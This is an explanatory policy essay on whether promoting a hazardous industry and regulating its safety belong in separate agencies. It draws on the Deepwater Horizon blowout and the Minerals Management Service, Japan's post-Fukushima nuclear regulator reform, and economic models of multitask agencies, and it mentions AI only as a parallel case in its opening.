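# Separating the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation: Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the case of AI

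## What it means to promote an industry and regulate its safety

Governments usually want a hazardous industry to grow, for the energy, jobs and revenue it brings, but they also want it not to kill people or pollute the land and sea. Critics have long argued that when one public body does both jobs, the wish for growth weakens its safety work, so the jobs belong in separate organisations. The United States acted on this argument after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and Japan did so after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The United States undid part of its reform in July 2026. Governments now face the same choice over AI, where a ministry that funds and promotes the technology may also house the body that tests it for danger.

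### Two accidents and one remedy

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, was plugging a well named Macondo so that a production facility could return to it later. The cement at the bottom, which should have kept oil and gas below the seafloor, had not sealed. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), staff of BP, which held the lease, and Transocean, which owned the rig, misread a pressure test and concluded that the seal was good. The crew then removed the heavy drilling mud that had held the oil and gas down, and for almost an hour nobody noticed that the well was flowing. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a sealing device on the seafloor, oil and gas had already passed above it, and they ignited on the rig. Eleven workers died and 17 were seriously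 injured. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Deepwater Horizon* puts the flow from the well at four million barrels over 87 days, while *Deepwater Horizon* by NOAA, the federal ocean agency, puts the amount that spilled into the Gulf at about 134 million gallons (3.2 million barrels). The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, was mainly responsible for offshore safety. It also leased the seabed to the oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them.

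On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck northern Japan. The tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Fuel in three of them melted, radioactive material escaped, and the authorities evacuated the surrounding towns. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Malaïka Bacon-Dussault, a lawyer at Canada's nuclear regulator, writes in *Independence of Nuclear Regulators in the Aftermath of the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* that METI's minister had the legal power to license reactors and NISA administered the safety rules.

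Both governments quickly announced the same kind of remedy. On 19 May 2010, with the well still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the division of MMS, which he said had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Department of the Interior, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010). Leasing would go to a new Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), safety to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), and revenue to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR). In Japan, Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for taking NISA out of METI. *Structured to Fail?*, by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, recounts that by the middle of August 2011 Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, had announced a new agency under the Environment Ministry. That plan changed before it took effect, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened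 instead in September 2012.

### The terms

*Promotion* is government work meant to make an industry grow. It includes subsidies, investment targets, export support and public advocacy, as well as leasing, since a company cannot drill in federal waters without a lease. Collecting royalties is a borderline case. MMS brought in about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue. Royalties rise with output, so an agency that collects them has a reason to dislike rules that hold production back, a point that critics of MMS emphasized.

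*Safety regulation* means setting, checking and enforcing requirements meant to prevent harm, with the power to refuse or stop an activity. Before 2011, Japan already had a safety body outside METI, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, with five commissioners and about 100 staff. It reviewed NISA's work as a third party, but METI decided whether to grant reactor licences, so the commission acted more as an outside reviewer than as a regulator.

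A *joint mandate* assigns promotion and safety regulation to one agency, or to agencies under one responsible minister. MMS clearly had one. The offshore law it administered called for both "expeditious and orderly development" of the seabed's resources and protection of people and the environment, with little guidance on how to weigh one against the other. NISA is a less obvious case because its own task was safety, but it fits the definition because the minister of METI was responsible for both promotion and safety regulation.

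*Structural separation* places the promotion of an industry and its safety regulation in different organisations. It is a matter of degree, and only one part of *independence in practice*, a regulator's real ability to decide against the promoters, which also depends on money, staff, law and appointments. The clearest contrast between the US nuclear and offshore regulators is in money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, draws about 90 per cent of its budget from fees it charges the companies it regulates, according to Bacon-Dussault. The offshore regulator got about 3 per cent of its budget that way in 2011, some $10 million a year. The argument for funding a regulator through fees, despite the apparent risk, is that they are compulsory, so companies cannot withhold them from an inspector they dislike, and politicians have less reason to cut the agency's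 funding when budgets are tight.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In 2010 the US government complained of both capture and a joint mandate. President Obama was describing capture when he spoke of "a scandalously close relationship" between the oil companies and their regulator, and Salazar was describing the joint mandate when he spoke of "conflicting missions".

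The movement of officials between an agency and its industry is a different problem from having one agency both promote and regulate that industry. About 14 months after leaving MMS, a former director joined a trade association whose stated purpose was to secure a favourable regulatory climate for offshore energy companies. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, raised the case with Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on Examination of The Department of the Interior's Oversight of Offshore Oil Drilling*. She asked whose interests he had served while in office, and left the question open. Even if he had served the industry's, an agency with no leases to sell or royalties to collect could have had the same director with the same next job in view. *Time*'s *Washington's Revolving Door* described experts in the arcane field of offshore drilling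 as a small community who move routinely between industry and government. Splitting an agency would not enlarge that community or solve this problem, but a rule on what officials may do after they leave might help.

Conversely, an inspector who owes the industry nothing can still work for a bureau whose head must answer for this year's lease sales. The investigation of the blowout offers some support for the distinction. Its chief counsel's team found no evidence that ethical lapses at MMS had played a part, in a passage reproduced by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. Yet the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which the team served, concluded in January 2011 that combining the duties had led to "a confusion of goals" and weakened MMS. The team's finding clears the agency of corruption in that one matter, but not of capture in the wider sense, since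 officials can defer to an industry honestly, and the Commission thought that MMS often did.

### How far apart

In any arrangement, it helps to identify the lowest official with authority over both promotion and safety regulation, because that person can trade safety against output without anyone else's consent.

| Arrangement | Example | Lowest official over both functions |
|---|---|---|
| Units in one bureau | MMS, 1982 to 2010 | The bureau's director, at the highest |
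| Bodies under one official or minister | BOEM and BSEE from 2011; NISA within METI | An assistant secretary; the minister of METI |
| Bodies under different ministers | Japan's plan of August 2011 | The prime minister, with the cabinet |
| Independent commission | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president, who appoints the members but cannot ordinarily direct their regulatory decisions |

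MMS had separate divisions for revenue collection and offshore management. But the offshore division handled both leasing and safety, the functions that later caused most concern.

The American reform of 2010 left promotion and safety regulation under a common superior, one or two levels higher than before. Salazar's order placed the leasing bureau and the safety bureau under the same assistant secretary, and only the revenue office under a different one. By the definition above, the Interior Department as a whole kept a joint mandate. The National Commission's co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly, objected that the separation did not go far enough while the divisions answered to one official, according to *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* in the construction trade magazine ENR.

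The replacement the Commission proposed does not fit neatly into any row of the table. It would be a safety authority housed in the Interior Department so that it could coordinate easily with the leasing office, but it would have its own statute and fee income. Its director would have an engineering or technical background and be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate for a term of five or six years. A regulator can be close to the promoters on the organization chart and still be hard for them to overrule if the law protects its head and its income. A body in a distant ministry can be easy for them to overrule if its budget and senior posts depend on their goodwill.

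### The Atomic Energy Commission

The model for both reforms was already decades old. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing nuclear power and ensuring its safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics alleged with growing force that the commission's safety rules were too lax to prevent a disaster or limit the harm from a meltdown. Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the commission. The act gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

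The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the usual example of the far end of the scale. It has five members, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one political party. Only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence; neither their own staff nor the president can do so. The law lets a president remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which on the traditional understanding excludes removal over policy. (Since 2025 the White House has challenged this understanding.)

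Even the NRC is not fully insulated from politics. Adam Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, written for the journal of a think tank that favours nuclear power, notes that presidents choose commissioners with policy aims in mind. The White House budget office approves the commission's spending plans and, more recently, its rules. Decisions need three votes, so a president or a Senate that leaves seats empty can nearly stop the commission's work. Stein also points out that the commission's mission is both to protect the public and to make the most of nuclear technology's contribution to the general welfare. On his reading, the 1974 division relieved the regulator of developing nuclear power but left it some duty towards the industry's growth. He concludes that the commission has been independent of the companies but never wholly of politics, and that Congress designed it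 that way.

### What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

For nuclear power, separation is also a matter of international law. Article 8(2) of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers land-based civil nuclear plants, obliges each member state to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. Article 8(1) requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff, so the treaty covers independence in practice as well as in structure.

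The obligation applies to functions, and the text does not specify how far apart they must be or require a separate ministry or commission. A 2010 IAEA safety standard refers to a regulator that is "effectively independent" in its safety decisions. This means the regulator can decide without undue pressure, including from opponents of nuclear power. Bacon-Dussault explains that it does not require complete separation from the rest of government. She also reports the concern that "effective" can mean different things in different countries.

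Japan's case shows how loosely a government could read the wording. In September 2010, six months before the accident, the government's draft of its periodic report under the Convention described METI's minister as the licensing authority, with NISA administering the rules from within the ministry. An IAEA review in 2007 had made recommendations on Japan's regulator without specifically raising its place beneath the promoting ministry. The Convention has no sanctions and relies on governments' common interest in safety. They examine each other's reports in confidence at meetings held at most three years apart. A state can therefore fall short of Article 8(2), or read it loosely, for years.

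### The question in testable form

Governments reorganise after disasters partly because a reorganisation is something they can announce. Carrigan argues that the reforms of 2010 and 2011 prove only that policymakers thought structure was at fault, or at least that changing it was a workable response to public anger. His study combines statistics on many US agencies with a history of MMS. It finds that regulators with other major duties generally perform worse, but that keeping conflicting duties together can still be better than dividing them.

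Factors other than the joint mandate could explain MMS's weak safety regulation. According to the National Commission, MMS was short of money and technical expertise, and either shortage could also weaken an agency responsible only for safety. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a gradual shift in American political and social preferences towards oil and gas production, and away from environmental and drilling safety, in the years before the spill. A separate safety bureau would have faced politicians with the same preferences.

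Proof that a joint mandate does harm would not show that dividing it does good. Leasing, plan approval and permitting depend on one another's information, and the Department of the Interior's *Fiscal 2012 Budget* warned that these processes could "come to a grinding halt" unless the new agencies preserved the links. In September 2010, the offshore regulator adopted a long-delayed rule requiring companies to run a documented safety management system. The leasing and safety bureaus did not formally separate until October 2011, so if drilling became safer afterwards, the rule may be the reason.

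Accident counts alone will rarely show whether a joint mandate weakens safety regulation, because the worst accidents are so rare. The Gulf of Mexico had 79 reported losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, and none released oil on the scale of Macondo. The regulator's conduct also has to serve as evidence: how often it inspects, what it refuses, whether it stops work when stopping is expensive, and how long it takes to issue a needed rule. With these measures, researchers could compare regulators of similar hazards, with similar money and expertise, to see whether those with a joint mandate oversee their industries less strictly or see more accidents. They could also test whether, when a government divides a joint mandate, oversight improves by more than the accompanying new rules, budgets and political attention would explain.

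## How two goals in one agency can weaken safety work, and when they help it

Economists and legal scholars have described several ways a joint mandate can weaken safety work, even when nobody in the agency is corrupt or lazy, as well as conditions in which it strengthens that work. Much of the disagreement is about how officials with two jobs divide their time and attention.

### What officials can count

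An offshore leasing office can report the acreage it leased this year and the money it raised, but nobody can count the accidents a safety office prevented. Where disasters are rare, an agency that has neglected inspections for ten years may have had as few disasters as one that has done them well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of this problem. They consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing, and so preferred a flat salary.

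In the model, the worker decides how much effort to give each task and finds effort burdensome. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus tied to each signal. If the tasks compete for the same attention, a larger bonus on one draws effort away from the others. So the harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus on the measurable one should be. The best contract can be a flat wage even when the employer can measure one task well.

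An employer can protect the task that nobody can measure in two other ways. One is to restrict the competing task or reduce the reward for it. The other is to split the work into two jobs, with the easily measured tasks in one and the rest in the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find this division worthwhile even when the two workers are identical. In government, the same split would let a leasing office work to targets, while inspectors on flat pay would have no lease sales to distract them.

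*Too Many Things to Do* (2009), by the law professor Eric Biber, applies this reasoning to federal agencies. It argues that an agency is most likely to neglect a goal when outsiders cannot easily measure it and it interferes with the agency's main goal. A goal that is hard to measure but does not interfere with the main goal may do well. Offshore safety is hard to measure, and it interferes with production because an inspector who stops a well also stops its output. On this account, an agency can drift away from what Congress told it to do even if industry has not captured it.

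Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which must supply timber and look after wildlife, watersheds and recreation. Some observers accuse it of putting timber first. Agencies in that position could find better ways to measure the goals they neglect, but Biber thinks many will not, because their history, sense of mission and staff's professional outlook favour the main goal.

### Budgets and careers

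Government officials mostly draw fixed salaries, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. Leasing officers are not paid by the acre, so if officials favour leasing, the reward must come from somewhere else.

One likely source of pressure to favor promotion over safety is the agency's need for funding and political support. A minister can announce a record lease sale but not a blowout that inspectors prevented. According to a review of Carrigan's work from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress nearly scrapped MMS in the 1990s, and the agency's value as a source of revenue helped to save it. Staff who remember such an episode know that raising revenue protects the agency, even if they get no bonus for it.

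Career incentives are another way that having two goals can weaken an agency's work. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, pointed out that officials work partly for the sake of promotion or a later job in private business. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, built a model on this idea, in which officials work hard because outsiders judge their talent by their results. When an agency has several missions, outsiders find it harder than when it has one to tell talent from luck or from a decision to concentrate on something else. Extra effort then does less for an official's reputation, so officials make less of it. The problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. The model also predicts that politicians will give such agencies less autonomy.

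This effect weakens work on all of an agency's goals, including leasing. To explain why safety in particular should suffer, we also have to assume that promoting the industry leads to better careers. That is plausible where an agency's senior posts go to people who know how to develop an oilfield or a reactor programme, and where the private employers who want its staff are the companies it regulates. But it has to be checked for each agency.

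### Disputes that nobody outside sees

When the director of a joint bureau settles a dispute between leasing staff and safety staff, Congress and the public may never learn of it. Carrigan recounts a House hearing in March 2010 at which critics raised a similar worry about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which both sets monetary policy and supervises banks. They feared it might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks it supervised, and so hide its own mistakes.

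A second agency makes such a dispute visible, but how much it changes depends on its powers. Biber distinguishes agencies that can only comment on another's decisions from those that can block them. Comments leave a record and may embarrass the other agency into collecting better information, but that agency can ignore them. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has more power because other federal agencies must consult it to ensure that their actions do not drive an endangered species to extinction, and citizens can sue to enforce this. The stronger arrangement leads to more litigation or takes up more of the president's or Congress's time. A separate safety bureau that can only advise the leasing bureau can therefore make its objections known but has little other influence.

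Dividing regulators can also guard against bribery and milder forms of collusion. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who may do favours for the company they oversee. When the government splits the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators, each has less discretion to abuse, and competition between them makes collusion easier to deter. The result holds if the regulators offer only deals that the company would accept whatever its private information. In a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that having two regulators limits the extra profit a company makes from private knowledge of its costs, but also makes the outcome less efficient.

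This work concerns regulatory capture rather than the joint mandate, so it does not quite fit the argument for separating promotion from safety, which people sometimes cite it to support. Its logic would apply equally to a government that had two rival bodies inspect the same rigs.

### A worked example

A small version of the multitask model shows how much depends on whether two tasks compete. The numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing. An agency chooses an effort e₁ for leasing and e₂ for safety. Each unit of effort brings a reward, in budget, praise or promotion, of b₁ = 1 for leasing and b₂ = 0.6 for safety. The effort costs

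½e₁² + ½e₂² + g·e₁·e₂

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. In the last term, if g is positive, work on one task raises the cost of the other, as when the same overstretched engineers do both. If g is negative, work on one lowers the cost of the other, as when a geological survey for a lease sale also shows where drilling will be dangerous.

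The agency increases its effort on each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁. Solving the pair for safety effort gives

e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁) / (1 − g²)

or zero if that is negative. Leasing effort has the same formula with the rewards swapped. A separate safety agency has no leasing work to help or hinder it, so it simply sets e₂ = b₂.

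| Arrangement | Reward for safety | Leasing effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agencies | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One agency, tasks compete (g = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| One agency, tasks help each other (g = −0.3) | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.99 |
| Two agencies | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| One agency, tasks compete (g = 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One agency, tasks help each other (g = −0.3) | 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.44 |

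When the tasks compete, combining them barely reduces leasing effort but cuts safety effort by more than three quarters. The reward for safety is unchanged, but leasing has the higher reward and each unit of leasing effort makes safety work harder, so the agency cuts safety first. If the reward for safety were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the agency would do no safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy also works here. If politicians lower the reward for leasing from 1 to 0.6, safety effort triples to 0.4 without reorganisation, although leasing effort also falls to 0.4.

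When the two tasks help each other, the joint agency makes a safety effort of 0.99, compared with 0.6 for a separate agency, because its leasing work already provides part of what the safety work needs. Splitting the joint agency would reduce both safety and leasing.

With a reward for safety of 0.1, a separate agency makes an effort of 0.1. Separation stops leasing from crowding out safety, but it does not give anyone more motivation to pursue safety. Even with this low reward, a joint agency does better if its tasks help each other.

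The example leaves out the reformers' main hope, that separation will change the rewards themselves. People may start to praise a safety agency for stopping wells once it has its own budget, head and hearings before Congress. If so, b₂ rises after the split, and the comparison above understates the benefit of separation.

### Why the tasks may need each other

Carrigan's theory distinguishes goals from tasks, because two goals can conflict even when the work they require overlaps. Before the Interior Department created MMS in 1982, its Bureau of Land Management handled offshore areas up to the sale of a lease, and the US Geological Survey managed the leases afterwards. The two agencies fought over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and left other work undone. At MMS, the staff who estimated how much oil lay under the seabed also helped the regulators, because they understood the geology.

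Defenders of the Federal Reserve made the same kind of argument at the 2010 hearing. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, said its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Other supporters said supervision gave it information it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. Congress partly sided with the critics, leaving bank supervision at the Federal Reserve but giving consumer protection to a new bureau with no other task. The bureau was still formally part of the Federal Reserve.

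Biber worries more than Carrigan about agencies with several goals, but also concedes that separating those goals is often not feasible. A decision to log a hillside, for example, affects both timber and wildlife, whichever agency makes it.

An agency can also keep its units apart by putting them in different cities or giving them separate procedures and staff with different skills. Carrigan finds that this reduces confusion about goals but makes it harder for the units to work together, so the trade-off remains.

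He also considers politics, such as the shift towards oil production in the years before the spill. Staff who put output first because the president and Congress clearly want it are not confused about their priorities. His statistics also suggest that unclear goals explain only part of the weaker performance of regulators with other major duties.

### Carrigan's model

To show how these forces combine, Carrigan sets up a game between one politician and either one or two agencies. The politician wants to prevent a large oil spill and to collect a set amount in oil taxes. Preventing the spill alone is worth α to her, collecting the taxes alone is worth 1 − α, and failing at both is worth nothing. α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α means she cares more about preventing the spill. Achieving both goals is worth 1 + δ, where δ is positive and measures the extra value she places on having both.

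The politician knows α, but a joint agency can only guess whether it is a particular high value or a particular low one, with a confidence c that runs from ½ (no idea) to 1 (certainty). This uncertainty is how the model represents goal ambiguity. The agencies can see conditions in the industry, but the politician cannot. Conditions for each goal are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. When they are favourable, the chance of success equals the share of the budget that the agency spends on the goal. When they are unfavourable, the goal fails however much the agency spends.

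The conditions for the two goals may also be linked, with a correlation of k. At k = 1 they are always good or bad together, at k = −1 they are always opposite, and at k = 0 they are unrelated. Carrigan considers this link his main addition to earlier models, which mostly left it out.

1. The politician decides whether to have one agency or two. The total budget is fixed at 1.
2. If she has two, she also fixes the budget of each. If she has one, she hands it the whole sum.
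3. A separate agency sees the conditions for its own goal. A joint agency sees both.
4. The joint agency divides its budget in the light of what it has seen, while the separate agencies can only spend what they have. Success or failure follows.

When only one goal is achievable, the joint agency spends all its money on that goal. When both are achievable, it gives safety a share of ½ + (2μ − 1)/(2δ), where μ is its best estimate of α. An unsure agency has an estimate close to ½, so it divides the money almost evenly in case its guess is wrong. With two agencies, the politician gives safety a share of ½ + (2α − 1)/(δ(1 + k)). She knows exactly what she wants, but she has to commit to a division of the money before anyone has seen the conditions.

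Comparing the payoffs, she does better with one agency when

2δ(1 − k²) + (1 + k)²(4α − 2μ − 1)(2μ − 1) > 4(2α − 1)²

The first term is the benefit of being able to move money as conditions change. The second depends on how well the agency understands the politician's wishes. The right-hand side grows as her preference for one goal becomes stronger, because she then loses less by fixing the budgets in advance. The formula covers cases in which she would fund both goals, and Carrigan shows in an appendix that the main results also hold in the other cases.

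The more the politician values achieving both goals together, the more she gains from a joint agency. Her gain is greatest when the conditions that make each goal achievable are unrelated, because she can then predict least. Ambiguity about her preferences makes a joint agency less useful, because an agency that hedges does not divide its resources as she would. This does relatively less harm when the conditions move together, since her own division would then be more even. Clearer instructions still help most in that case, because the agency needs to know her preferences only when both goals are achievable, which happens more often. However, if the agency has guessed her preferences wrongly, she is better off when it is unsure of its guess.

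In Carrigan's model, a politician can be better off with a joint mandate that makes spills more likely, because her payoff counts everything she wants, revenue as well as safety. This happens, for example, when α = 0.75, δ = 4/3 and c = 0.6, values he uses in one of his own comparisons, and the conditions are unrelated. This politician clearly prefers safety, and with two agencies she gives it 87.5 per cent of the budget. Put into his formulas, these values give her an expected payoff of 0.38 with two agencies and 0.46 with one, so she should combine them. Yet combining them lowers the chance of preventing the spill from 44 to 38 per cent, while raising the chance of meeting the tax target from 6 to 37 per cent.

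Its other assumptions also favour combining. Carrigan supposes that agencies faithfully try to do what the politician wants, which rules out capture, career motives and any drift towards work that staff can count. He does this to isolate the trade-off between ambiguity and coordination, and cites research showing that politicians have a good deal of control over agencies. He also assumes a single politician, which sets aside disputes between Congress and the president, and a fixed budget, so the politician cannot respond to a drilling boom by paying for more inspectors.

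Models that don't assume a faithful agency offer less support for joint mandates. Carrigan himself notes that Dewatripont and colleagues give little reason to combine missions. In 2002, the political scientist Michael Ting modeled officials whose preferences differ from the politician's. He found that the politician would consider combining tasks only if she wanted more done on both than the officials did.

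Carrigan also writes that goals usually belong in separate agencies when outside events push them in opposite directions. But his own payoffs imply the reverse in the extreme case where conditions always favour exactly one goal at a time. A joint agency then puts its whole budget into the favoured goal, which gives the politician an average payoff of ½. Two agencies with fixed budgets give her at most half of α or half of 1 − α, whichever is larger, and that is always less.

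This is because safety spending in the model achieves nothing in bad conditions, which is a serious weakness for thinking about safety. Carrigan's example of opposed conditions is a rise in the price of oil, which makes taxes easier to collect and spills harder to prevent. In the model, a joint agency then moves its entire budget from safety to tax collection, and the politician approves. Real regulators would want more inspectors in a boom. If safety money did the most good when conditions were worst, the case for a safety agency with its own protected budget would look much stronger.

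## The Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon blowout

The Gulf of Mexico had 65 producing deepwater wells in 1985 and more than 600 in 2009. MMS had 55 inspectors at the start of that boom and about 60 in the Gulf at the end, when they had almost 4,000 facilities to visit. Few people now defend this oversight, but opinions differ on whether the joint mandate was to blame, or whether Congress, several presidents and much of the public wanted oil so much that any agency would have overseen the drilling just as weakly.

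### Why the Interior Department created it

In the early 1980s the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, collected the royalties that companies owed on oil and gas from federal land, and it relied heavily on the companies' own figures. A commission led by the accountant David Linowes found that the government was missing out on hundreds of millions of dollars. In response, James Watt, President Reagan's interior secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in January 1982 to collect the royalties.

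Four months later, by an order of 10 May 1982, Watt also gave the new agency the offshore duties of the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) and the Geological Survey, whose duplicated work had drawn complaints from Congress. The merger also suited his wider aims. According to *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011), Watt wanted to "drill more" to end the country's dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and he turned to the Gulf when states on the other coasts resisted.

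Watt did this by order, using his power to reassign duties within his department, and Congress accepted it by funding the new agency. No statute defined MMS's purpose. Rebecca Watson, an assistant interior secretary under George W. Bush, told The Denver Post (2010) that this gave the agency "an uncertain foundation". Its instructions came from the separate laws it administered on leasing, royalties and the environment, and nothing ranked one law above another.

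Honigsberg's history of the disaster gives 10 May 1982 the same importance as 20 April 2010, because Watt put the regulation of offshore drilling and the collection of its revenue in one agency on the earlier date. This argument depends on his claim that BLM had regulated offshore drilling while the Geological Survey only collected the money. Carrigan's account, which is the usual one, contradicts this and says the Geological Survey managed the leases after BLM sold them. If Carrigan is right, one agency had already handled both revenue and safety for decades, and Watt added leasing.

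### Colorado and the Gulf

By 2010 MMS had roughly 1,600 staff in two main divisions. Minerals Revenue Management collected royalties on production from all federal land, onshore and offshore. It had its headquarters in Washington but did most of its work in Lakewood, Colorado. The offshore division ran lease sales, reviewed companies' plans and inspected their rigs, mostly from a regional office near New Orleans. Each division had an associate director, who reported to the agency's director and deputy directors.

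MMS collected more than $210 billion in revenue between 1983 and 2010. From 1993 Congress let it fund part of its budget from its collections, and from 1998 these often covered 40 to 50 per cent of its discretionary budget, according to Honigsberg. Because leases brought in some of its funding, MMS had a reason to sell more of them, although the same money also paid for inspectors.

The agency's royalty accountants in Colorado had little need to deal with its drilling inspectors in Louisiana, but leasing and safety were much closer. In the Gulf office, both came under one regional director, and the head of field operations, an engineer, had the legal authority to approve exploration and drilling plans. Environmental scientists who wanted a plan changed had to persuade him. Chris Oynes, who ran the Gulf office for more than a decade, said that he gave equal weight to speedy development and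 environmental safeguards, both of which the law required. He may well have done so, but no other office had to agree with how he balanced them.

### How MMS oversaw the Macondo well

MMS's oversight of an offshore well began years before drilling. The agency drew up a five-year programme of lease sales, then held the auctions, and wrote environmental impact statements for both stages. The statements covered vast areas of sea and left the risks of individual wells to later reviews. BP won the lease for the block containing Macondo at a sale in March 2008.

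BP then had to submit an exploration plan saying where and how it meant to drill. MMS approved the plan in April 2009 without a separate environmental review, using a "categorical exclusion", an exemption for kinds of activity that the government expects to do no significant harm. The Interior Department had adopted this exclusion in the 1980s, when hardly anyone drilled in deep water, and it covered most plans in the central and western Gulf. The statement for the lease sale had left the details to this later stage, but the exclusion meant that MMS did not have to examine them.

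MMS could have taken longer to review the Macondo plan, according to *The Minerals Management Service*, an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. President Obama had blamed the law, saying that its 30-day limit for deciding on a plan left no time for a proper review. But a lawsuit in November 2008 had established that the 30 days began only when MMS declared a plan complete.

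An engineer in one of the Gulf district offices then reviewed the application for a drilling permit, which covered the well's design and the blowout preventer. The preventer's blind shear rams are a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. A 2003 rule required companies to show that their rams could cut the pipe they were using at the pressures they expected. BP's application did not include this evidence, and the MMS engineer who approved the application testified in May 2010 that he had not looked for the evidence.

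Crews revise a well's design as they drill, and each important change needed approval too. On 16 April 2010, four days before the blowout, BP asked for permission to set the upper cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seafloor. BP planned to replace the mud with seawater down to that depth before setting the plug, so a deeper plug meant removing more mud. MMS rules normally required such a plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seafloor, but they allowed exceptions that were at least as safe. An official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The National Commission could not tell what, if anything, the official had done to check that the deeper plug was as safe as the normal procedure (reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011).

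MMS had no rules on other critical points. It did not require a negative-pressure test, which the crew misread on the night of the blowout, or prescribe how to run one. It had no detailed requirements for testing the cement either. A diligent engineer in the district office would have had to go beyond the written rules to stop BP.

An MMS inspector visited the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April 2010 and reported no violations. The visit could not have covered decisions that BP and Transocean made two and three weeks later, and nobody from MMS was on board when the crew ran the negative pressure test. After the accident, a review for the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* found that almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought their training was insufficient. Some said they relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

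Penalties did little to make up for limited inspections. The maximum fine was $35,000 a day for each violation, while hiring a rig like the Deepwater Horizon cost about $500,000 a day. Brian doubted that MMS always collected even these fines. She told Congress that the company which seemed to have received MMS's largest fine between 2000 and 2009 could find no evidence that MMS had imposed it.

The National Commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that supplied the cement. MMS was supposed to catch such mistakes, and at Macondo it had several chances to do so.

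### Warnings and a rule that took two decades

MMS had paid for research into several of these dangers. Consultants' reports to the agency in 2001, 2002 and 2003 recommended that blowout preventers carry two sets of blind shear rams and questioned how reliable the backup systems were. MMS did not require a second set, and the Deepwater Horizon had only one. The Interior Department went back to the old research when it hurriedly wrote new safety recommendations in May 2010. A filing in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, the lawsuit in which offshore companies challenged the drilling moratorium, lists four earlier MMS studies among the documents the department considered.

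The safety management rule issued in September 2010 had an even longer history. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea killed 167 people. In 1991 MMS proposed that every operator in American waters run a documented programme for finding and controlling the hazards of its operations. The companies preferred to do this voluntarily, and the American Petroleum Institute published a recommended practice in 1993. MMS did not return to the idea of a rule until 2006. In 2009 it proposed one that covered only part of the original scheme, and that proposal was still pending when the well blew out. The National Commission's *Final Report*, published as *Deep Water*, blames the delay on resistance from industry and from sceptical political appointees in the agency.

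The delay may have led to deaths well before Macondo. Weaver, a law professor at the University of Houston, cites the Commission's finding that American waters had more than four times as many offshore deaths per hour worked as European waters between 2004 and 2009. Many of the same companies operate in both, so the Commission thought that differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. Its figures cover all kinds of fatal accidents, few of them blowouts. They are good evidence that American offshore regulation was weak, but they don't show why, because Europe's rules differed from America's in many ways besides who enforced them.

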